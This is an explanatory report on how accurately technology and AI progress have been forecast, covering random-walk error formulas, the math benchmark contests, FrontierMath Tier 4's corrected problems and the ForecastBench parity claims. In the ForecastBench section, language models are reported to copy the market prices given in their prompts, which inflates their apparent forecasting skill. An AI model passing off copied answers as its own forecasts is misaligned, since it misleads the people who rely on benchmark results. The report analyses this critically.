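A θ of 0.63 best matched the errors in the backtest, and it makes the standard error about 38% larger. Averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave a θ of only 0.25, which would make the standard error about 21% larger. Farmer and Lafond chose the higher value because it fitted the errors, so it may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as occasional changes in the underlying rate.

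The paper's forecast for solar panels shows how much correlation between yearly shocks matters. Prices had fallen by about 10% a year, and the standard deviation of the yearly changes, K, was 0.15 on a natural logarithmic scale. Using 33 yearly changes and a θ of 0.63, which sets the strength of the correlation, the paper put the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%. With independent shocks, the chance would have been about 1%.

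### From an error in doublings to an error in the date

Suppose a capability has a yearly noise K of 0.5 doublings and a record of six yearly changes. Two years ahead, the error variance is 0.25 × (2 + 4/6), or 0.67, so the standard error (its square root) is about 0.8 doublings. Four years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/6), or 1.67, and the standard error is about 1.3 doublings.

Dividing these figures by the number of doublings per year gives approximate errors in the crossing date. An error of 0.8 doublings is about five months if the capability doubles every six months, and about ten months if it doubles once a year.

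| | Threshold two years away | Threshold four years away |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, independent shocks | 0.8 doublings | 1.3 doublings |
| Error in date, doubling every 6 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Error in date, doubling every 12 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| Standard error, θ = 0.63 | 1.0 doublings | 1.6 doublings |
| Error in date, doubling every 6 months | 6 months | 10 months |
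| Error in date, doubling every 12 months | 12 months | 20 months |

One standard error covers only about two thirds of outcomes. A 95% range usually extends about two standard errors in each direction, but here it extends about 2.6 because six yearly changes give only a rough estimate of K. In the first section's invented example, task length doubles every six months and reaches the 32-hour threshold after two years, in January 2028. With K at 0.5 and independent shocks, the 95% range runs from about March 2027 to July 2029. It extends further on the late side because the error grows with time.

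A K of 0.5 may also be too low for something that improves this quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress was also noisier, and they fitted two lines to the relationship. At two doublings a year, one line gives a K of about 0.9 doublings and the other about 1.5, which would make the errors in the table two to three times as large. Both figures are extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only about 1.2 doublings a year.

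### Trends compared with expert opinion

Cost backtests cover only technologies with a measurable trend. In broader retrospective reviews, researchers collect old predictions of many kinds, including expert opinion, and check which came true.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared nine forecast attributes and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall and the best at predicting when an event would happen. Experts made the largest number of predictions that eventually came true, so they were better at predicting whether an event would happen at all. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

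Carie Mullins, one of the paper's four authors, also reported on the project to the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an earlier round checked 310 forecasts. For the larger round, the team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Six of the eight methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and numerical trends had the highest success rate.

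In other reviews, the share of forecasts that proved correct depended heavily on the field. In George Wise's 1976 review of 18 areas of technology, summarised in O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, it ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45%. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct.

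Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) gave forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76. They also reported that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that had either materialised or still looked promising. A forecast can meet that looser standard without getting the date right, so the 89% is little evidence of how well forecasters can predict when a threshold will be crossed.

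Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that these reviews offered few lessons. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be right or wrong depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. The reviews also usually lack a simple baseline to show how hard the questions were, and Muehlhauser didn't find Fye and Mullins's random-guess comparisons convincing.

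The lack of a baseline particularly weakens the case for quantitative methods. Forecasters can extrapolate only where someone has already measured a trend, and those questions may be easier, while experts are also asked questions for which no data exist. A fair comparison would give both methods the same questions. The reviews support using a measured trend to estimate when an event will happen and asking experts whether it is feasible, but without such a comparison they don't show how much accuracy the trend adds.

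Experts can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside trends.

### How far the results apply to AI

The error formula applies to any measure that behaves like a random walk with drift, not only to costs. It gives AI forecasters a sensible minimum width for their forecast ranges, though it is less certain that AI measures follow such a random walk.

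Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their backtests only if its unit kept the same function and its record had no gaps for at least ten years. A kilowatt-hour is the same unit today as it was in 1980, but testers replace or revise AI benchmarks every few years. Quality changes also affect some of the backtest data, since a modern television does far more than an early one. Farmer and Lafond think better units would have improved their forecasts, so less stable units should make AI forecasts worse.

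AI records are also short, and frequent model releases only partly make up for this. In a random walk, the estimated rate depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. Thirty models released over six years therefore give no more precise an estimate of the rate than seven yearly values would, although they give a better estimate of the noise. METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019, so m is only about seven for that series.

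Relying on two values makes measurement errors more serious. If m is six and the latest capability measurement is one doubling too high, the forecast starts one doubling too high and its estimated rate is too high by a sixth of a doubling per year. After four years, the forecast is too high by about 1.7 doublings. The formula doesn't account for this error because it treats every measurement as exact. Fitting a line through all the points reduces the influence of the last one, but the usual error bars for such a line assume that shocks don't accumulate.

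The biggest difference may be in how the technologies were chosen. Farmer and Lafond selected them mainly because data were available, then kept only those that had clearly improved over the whole record. They dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working halfway through those records couldn't have known which technologies would pass that test. Lafond and colleagues warn that their database comes from published experience curves and isn't a representative sample. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, but this can't show how the missing technologies would have changed the results.

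AI forecasters can introduce the same bias by choosing a benchmark because its scores have been rising quickly. Part of that rise may come from a run of favourable shocks, and the formula assumes that the forecaster chose the series without looking at its past growth.

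## Forecasts of AI in mathematics compared with the results

A forecast recorded before anyone knows the result is a harder test than a backtest. There have been several rounds of such forecasts about AI in mathematics since 2021.

### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Participants predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The four were MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options; MMLU, the 57-subject exam described earlier; Something Something v2, a test of video recognition; and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a model still recognises images altered to fool it.

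| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025.

The MATH forecast error was large partly by coincidence. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day the question closed. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the previous best was about 7%. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

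Weak incentives may have contributed, since the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark over four years. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score on MATH without that limit. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

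Sarma and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that both AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress. No group of experts had registered forecasts for the first year, so the evidence about experts for that year is anecdotal and comes from Steinhardt's conversations and his own expectations.

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too optimistic about MATH and too cautious about MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he had. Hypermind's forecasters were about right on MATH but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two advances already published at the time would have given 74.2%.

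Two questions are too few to rank forecasters, and the contest's rules also affected the answer. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the rules didn't allow.

### Odds on an Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students, was one subject of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities and then debated for four months. Neither group changed the other's views much.

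The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have resolved. For four AI tests, it gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result. One of these tests, QuALITY, measures comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
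| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single 2.3% forecast can be sound even if the event happens. Four such results together are stronger evidence of a mistake, although they aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them. The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole set of questions.

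Part of that advantage may have come from timing. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt notes that Minerva's 50% score appeared around the time those forecasts were due, and that the experts may have heard about it sooner.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, also gave low odds that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market based on their disagreement, lists Christiano's estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

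In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *Math competitions* gives three of that year's six problems a difficulty rating of 7, two a rating of 8 and one a rating of 9. Unreleased models, including a version of Google's Deep Think, solved all but the hardest. With so few problems, the date when AI reaches the standard depends partly on which ones the organisers set. If two of the 2025 problems had been rated 9, AI systems might have reached it later.

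### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. Two are public, so scores were based on the other 48.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%, or two to three problems. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that the record had risen from 19% to 31% by late January 2026, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a record of 38%. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system built for mathematical work, reached 48%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has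 fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

However, Epoch AI changed the test between May and September. On 11 May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that the update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 41 private ones. Astra's 97.6% therefore means it solved 40 of those 41 problems.

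OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the original 48 private problems with their solutions, but there is no sign in the scores that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

### The S-curve and the logit transform

A test score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady progress in ability doesn't produce a straight line of scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, use an S-shaped curve:

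score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α is smaller for a benchmark whose tasks vary more in difficulty, so that its scores rise more gradually. Equal steps in capability then produce unequal steps in score:

| α(C − D) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
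| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The logit transform reverses the curve:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of a score equals α(C − D), so if capability (C) rises at a steady pace, the logit rises in a straight line. A forecaster can extend that line and convert it back into a percentage. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability has risen roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which supports this approach.

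On the logit scale, the 2021 forecasters were still much too cautious. The MATH score started at 6.9%, a logit of −2.60. They expected the logit to rise by 0.67 in the first year, but it rose by 2.61, about four times as much. On MMLU, which started at 44%, the logit rose a little less than twice as much as they expected.

MATH was harder to forecast because it began on the flat part of the curve, where scores barely rise as models improve. A test on which models score 7% could be slightly too hard for them or far too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks for this reason. The newest mathematics test also starts on the flat part of the curve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%), which is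 far too few to estimate when AI will cross a given threshold.

### Extrapolating from two points

Suppose a forecaster in May 2026 knew only that the best score had risen from 5% in July 2025 to 48%, and wanted to estimate when it would reach 97.6%.

A straight line rises 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 49.6 points take 11.5 months, so the line reaches 97.6% around the end of April 2027.

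On the logit scale, the two scores are −2.94 and −0.08, a rise of about 0.286 a month. The target is 3.71, so the remaining 3.79 would take about 13 months, which gives June 2027. This date is later because the curve flattens near the top.

Astra reached the score in September 2026, about seven months earlier than the straight line had forecast and about nine months earlier than the logit line had. For that month, the straight line gives 65% and the logit line 74%.

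Two points can't show how much scores scatter around a trend, but these two probably weren't misleading, since the logit line passes through about 25% in late January, when the actual record was 31%. Comparing a research system with ordinary models doesn't explain the delay either, because extra software around a model would tend to raise the May score, making the estimated rate too fast and the date too early. The choice of threshold does matter. If Astra had missed one more problem, it would have scored 95%, which the logit line reaches about two and a half months sooner.

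Faulty problems caused most of the error. A blog post about the correction, *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, gives the AI co-mathematician about 75.6% on the new version. If the system had not changed, about 28 of the 50 points between May and September came from repairing the test and 22 from newer, better models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day the corrected version appeared.

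A forecaster can adjust for faulty problems by dividing each score by the highest score that seems possible. If a third of the problems are unsolvable as written, the highest possible score is 67%, and the scores of 5% and 48% become 7.5% and 72% of the valid problems. The full list of corrections and removals suggests that as many as 19 of the 48 private problems were faulty, which would lower the highest possible score to 60%.

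| Assumed ceiling on the old test | Straight line reaches 97.6% | Logit line reaches 97.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (scores taken at face value) | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 67% (the notice of 11 May) | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 60% (the corrections of 12 June) | August 2026 | November 2026 |

With either lower ceiling, the forecasts come much closer to the actual date. This calculation was made in hindsight, although anyone who had read the May notice could have made the adjustment in the second row at the time. It also assumes that no system received credit for a faulty problem. As a check, the 60% ceiling implies that the AI co-mathematician had solved 79% of the valid problems, which is close to its 75.6% on the corrected test.

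Bettors were also too cautious. In a snapshot of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, they gave only a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of 2026, and they considered 60% to 70% the most likely range. The snapshot has no date, so it's unclear how much they knew. The market's rules also allow scores on an updated test of comparable difficulty, so bettors had to guess whether Epoch AI would revise the problems.

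### Why forecasts were too low

New training methods are one possible explanation for the surprise, because extrapolating a trend doesn't account for them. In 2022, Steinhardt published a list of expected improvements that he thought might add about 14 points to the MATH record within a year. The actual gain was 18 points. Some of it came from GPT-4 being a better base model. He suspects that much of the rest came from training it on solutions written out step by step, since a similar technique had raised another model from 74% to 82% on a different mathematics test. GPT-4 set the MMLU record without any special training for the exam. New methods therefore help to explain the surprise in mathematics, but the MMLU result came mainly from larger models and more training data.

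Another possible explanation is inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that in November 2025 it raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. Some of the later gains probably depended on this change.

Repeated attempts helped less. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 on the problems together solved only one that no other run in Epoch's records had solved. GPT-5 Pro, a setting that uses a great deal of computing per answer, scored only 13% on Tier 4 in 2025. Additional compute seems to have helped mainly in combination with better models. The effects of the two are hard to separate because developers now train models specifically to make use of longer reasoning.

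The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, which suggests that a general habit of caution doesn't explain why they underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were also at least 30 times too high.

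General caution among forecasters therefore doesn't explain the record. A more specific explanation is that they gave too little weight to recent AI results. Hypermind's forecasters did this when their median forecast for MMLU was below what published methods could already achieve. Effort may also matter. Steinhardt thinks experts did better in 2023 partly because they were making formal forecasts with money at stake, whereas his impression of experts' views the year before came from hallway conversations.

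### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts overestimated AI progress, as in the 2021 contest, where progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a later, broader survey of 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. RE-Bench, the least familiar of the survey's five tests, measures machine-learning research work, and a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.

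| Benchmark | Score given to forecasters | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, underestimated progress on two, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty problems in that test may partly explain the overestimate. Epoch AI doubted that they had held scores down, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that models could legitimately score at most about 84%. The FrontierMath forecast matched the published score, but that score understated what the models could do because it came from the old version of the test, which had errors in 42% of its problems.

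Most respondents came through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

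The best-known failures may still make forecasters look less accurate than they were. Sarma and colleagues mention MATH in their summary of the 2021 contest but leave out the two benchmarks on which forecasters did reasonably well. The original reviews are less open to this bias because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported all that had resolved. On the tournament's full set of 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. They also did no better than simple trend extrapolation, and even the median forecast showed no clear advantage over it.

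Reviewing forecasts before all the questions have resolved can bias the results toward fast progress. If a question asks when AI will do something, fast progress resolves it early, while slow progress leaves it open. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) could assess 69 of 111 questions, some of which had horizons of more than six years. Questions with a fixed date, such as the best score on 30 June, avoid this bias because they resolve on that date however fast progress is. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would supply many more fixed-date questions.

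## Predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that language models would match superforecasters in November 2026. It extended the trend in models' scores on ForecastBench, its benchmark of forecasting ability. The estimate therefore depends on the gap between models and superforecasters and on the models' rate of improvement, and it can be checked against later results. Other predictions varied widely. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who announced the estimate in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, mention there that the statistician Nate Silver expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two.

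### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions about future events, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The institute releases a new set of questions every two weeks, and models give a probability for each one.

By October 2025, each set had 500 yes-or-no questions. Half were dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public records. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The other half were market questions, which came from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. One asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. Looking up how often something has happened before helps with dataset questions, while market questions more often require judgement about a one-off event.

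The Brier score measures the error of a forecast:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Plain averages would mislead when forecasters answer different questions, because some sets are easier. The institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions, this is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the price was 60%, a forecaster said 70%, and the event happened. The forecaster's 0.09 minus the market's 0.16 gives −0.07, and a negative result means the forecaster did better than the market. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a statistical model to all the scores together:

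score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The model can compare two forecasters who never answered the same question, as long as other forecasters connect them through shared questions. For example, if A and B answered some of the same questions, and B and C answered others in common, the model can compare A with C. Each extra link adds uncertainty. The institute then converts the results back to the usual Brier scale and gives the two question types equal weight.

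There are two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models work without tools or market prices. The October estimate came from the Tournament leaderboard, where developers may give models web search or special training, or combine several models. Models there also see each market question's price, usually from ten days before the forecasts are due.

The human scores come from a single round. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, counts 39 superforecasters, who all gave their forecasts on 21 July 2024. They answered 200 questions and beat the best language model of the time (p < 0.001). The models did only about as well as the median answer from a survey of the general public.

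### The estimate of October 2025

By October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The linear formula gives:

time left = (0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 1.25 years

This is 15 months, but the formula doesn't say when the 15 months begin.

| Starting point | Date of parity |
|---|---|
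| GPT-4.5's release, February 2025 | May 2026 |
| The institute's fitted line | November 2026 |
| Publication of the estimate, October 2025 | January 2027 |

Counting from the publication date ignores that the model was already eight months old. The institute waits 50 days before it lists a new model, so GPT-5, released in August, was not yet on the leaderboard. Counting from the model's release date is better, but it still gives a predicted date six months earlier than the published one.

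The difference comes from the fitted line. To reach 0.081 in November 2026 at 0.016 a year, the line must have been at about 0.109 in February 2025. GPT-4.5 was therefore 0.008 better than the trend, or half a year of progress. A forecaster should start from GPT-4.5's score, as in the random-walk model for technology costs, if they think the model was really that good, and from the line if they think the score was partly luck.

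GPT-4.5's score was suspect because the model could copy market prices from its prompt. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year on the Baseline leaderboard, where models can't copy, but by only 0.015 a year on the Tournament leaderboard, so copying had hidden some of the models' progress as well as inflating their scores.

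The institute's 95% interval for parity ran from December 2025 to January 2028. It also estimated parity separately for dataset questions (June 2026) and market questions (March 2026). Both dates are earlier than the combined one, even though the combined score is an average of the two types, because a different model led on each type (OpenAI's o3 on dataset questions, GPT-4.5 on market questions) and no single model matched both leaders.

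Small errors in the scores matter because the gap is so small. If either score was wrong by 0.005, the date would move by almost four months. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the adjustment could compare them only indirectly, through other models.

### Revisions in early 2026

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the company Cassi shared the best AI score, 0.102. The best score a year earlier was 0.117, and at that rate of improvement, 0.015 a year, closing the remaining gap would take about 14 months. Grok had made its forecasts in October 2025, which puts parity around the end of 2026. In this first revision, the institute's own trend line again gave November 2026, with a slightly narrower interval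 of January 2026 to November 2027.

Grok's score of 0.102 looks slightly worse than the 0.101 that GPT-4.5 had in October, but the gap with the superforecasters had shrunk from 0.020 to 0.017. The superforecasters' score had gone from 0.081 to 0.085, although they had made no new forecasts. Scores change as new questions enter the calculation, so a forecaster can measure the gap between two entries on the same date but can't treat scores from different dates as a trend.

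A change of units in March made this easier to miss. The institute began to publish a Brier Index, on which higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50:

index = (1 − √(Brier score)) × 100

In April, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. An AI system first passed them on 29 June, and by August it led by 76.6 to 75.6. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' drop of almost five points came only from a change in the rescaling. The newer questions were harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index.

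Without the rescaling, superforecasters stayed 0.017 better than the market price throughout, while the best AI system was about 0.002 worse than the market in April and 0.022 better in August. That is a gain of 0.024 in four months, whereas the October estimate was based on a gain of 0.015 a year on these questions. Some of the gain may be luck, but AI overtook superforecasters on market questions in a jump that a linear trend would not have predicted.

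### The claim of parity in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model produce the final probability.

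The institute tested whether each system could be as accurate as superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 14% of the time. All four p-values are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equal accuracy.

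A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because there may be too few questions to tell them apart. A noisier test therefore makes parity easier to claim. A stricter test would set a margin beforehand, such as 0.005, and require the data to rule out any larger gap.

Below its headline, the Forecasting Research Institute cautioned that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. It added that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. The evidence was stronger on dataset questions, where AI systems had matched superforecasters in May. Seventeen submissions now ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions.

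### Objections to the claim

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* about a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers can check its objections against the data.

It said nobody had shown whether the leading systems were forecasting or copying market prices. It cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and explained one forecast by saying it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

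Dominus's analysis helps show how far copying the market price could explain scores on ForecastBench. A forecaster who submitted the price given in the prompt would have had an index of 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. About three quarters of the leaderboard's entries scored no higher. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it exactly. Cassi's system scored 76.6, which copying can't explain. It does use the market price, since one version rechecks its forecast when the two differ widely, but superforecasters also saw the prices.

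The age of the human forecasts is a more serious problem. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, and these made up half of their overall score. Dominus gives 95% intervals for each side's advantage over the market price: 0.002 to 0.035 for superforecasters and 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between these advantages runs from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. The data are therefore consistent with a human lead on market questions as large as the overall gap in October 2025.

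Good Judgment adds that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally discuss and update them. If so, the baseline understates what a team of superforecasters can do. Dominus did test whether the two sides' different mixes of questions had distorted the comparison, and found an effect of less than 0.001.

Testing many systems also raises the chance that one will appear to match superforecasters through luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with enough attempts, one system will pass by chance. Cassi's standard error on market questions is about 0.009. If ten equally good systems had independent errors of that size, the luckiest would look about 0.014 better than it was, nearly three times Cassi's lead of 0.005 over superforecasters.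 The real effect is probably smaller, because the systems answer many of the same questions and so share much of their error.

Dominus tested 527 leaderboard entries against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters were significantly better only without the correction. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for them because others had already singled them out, but this argument is weak for Cassi because the institute had named it for being at the top of the same leaderboard.

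The institute has accepted the main criticism of its baseline and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It defended its scoring to Dominus by arguing that tournament systems can use tools to look up current prices, so the price on the due date is the right standard for them. Good Judgment fears that if superforecasters again forecast only once, the new baseline will go out of date as the old one did. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both superforecasters and AI systems update their forecasts.

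### Metaculus's separate test

Metaculus runs something closer to that contest in its FutureEval programme, where AI systems and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions each season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the Spring 2026 season, Metaculus picked the ten bots for the opposing team by their results on other questions, which removes most of the advantage of picking bots that happened to be lucky on the questions being scored.

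For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results so far for bots compared with professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

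| Season | Bots' average score | Significant lead for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Bots fell further behind professionals up to mid-2025, then closed almost the whole gap by the next season in the table. A forecaster who extended the series in mid-2025 would have concluded that bots would never catch up. Part of the decline came from a change in the test. Metaculus notes that the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and that professionals tend to have a larger lead on the numerical and multiple-choice questions added in 2025.

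The table also shows that statistical indistinguishability is a weak threshold. By that standard, bots reached parity in the last quarter of 2024, when they were 8.9 points behind, and lost it three months later.

In Summer 2026, the gap between the professionals and the bots was 0.26 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be up to about six points in either direction. The professionals also did better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

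Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass the Metaculus community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. The Summer result doesn't directly test this projection, because it was based on a leaderboard of ordinary models that all receive the same prompt, whereas the best tournament bots have custom software for research and for combining forecasts. If ordinary models lag behind these bots, the mid-2027 date could still be right for them, even though the bots came close to a tie in 2026.

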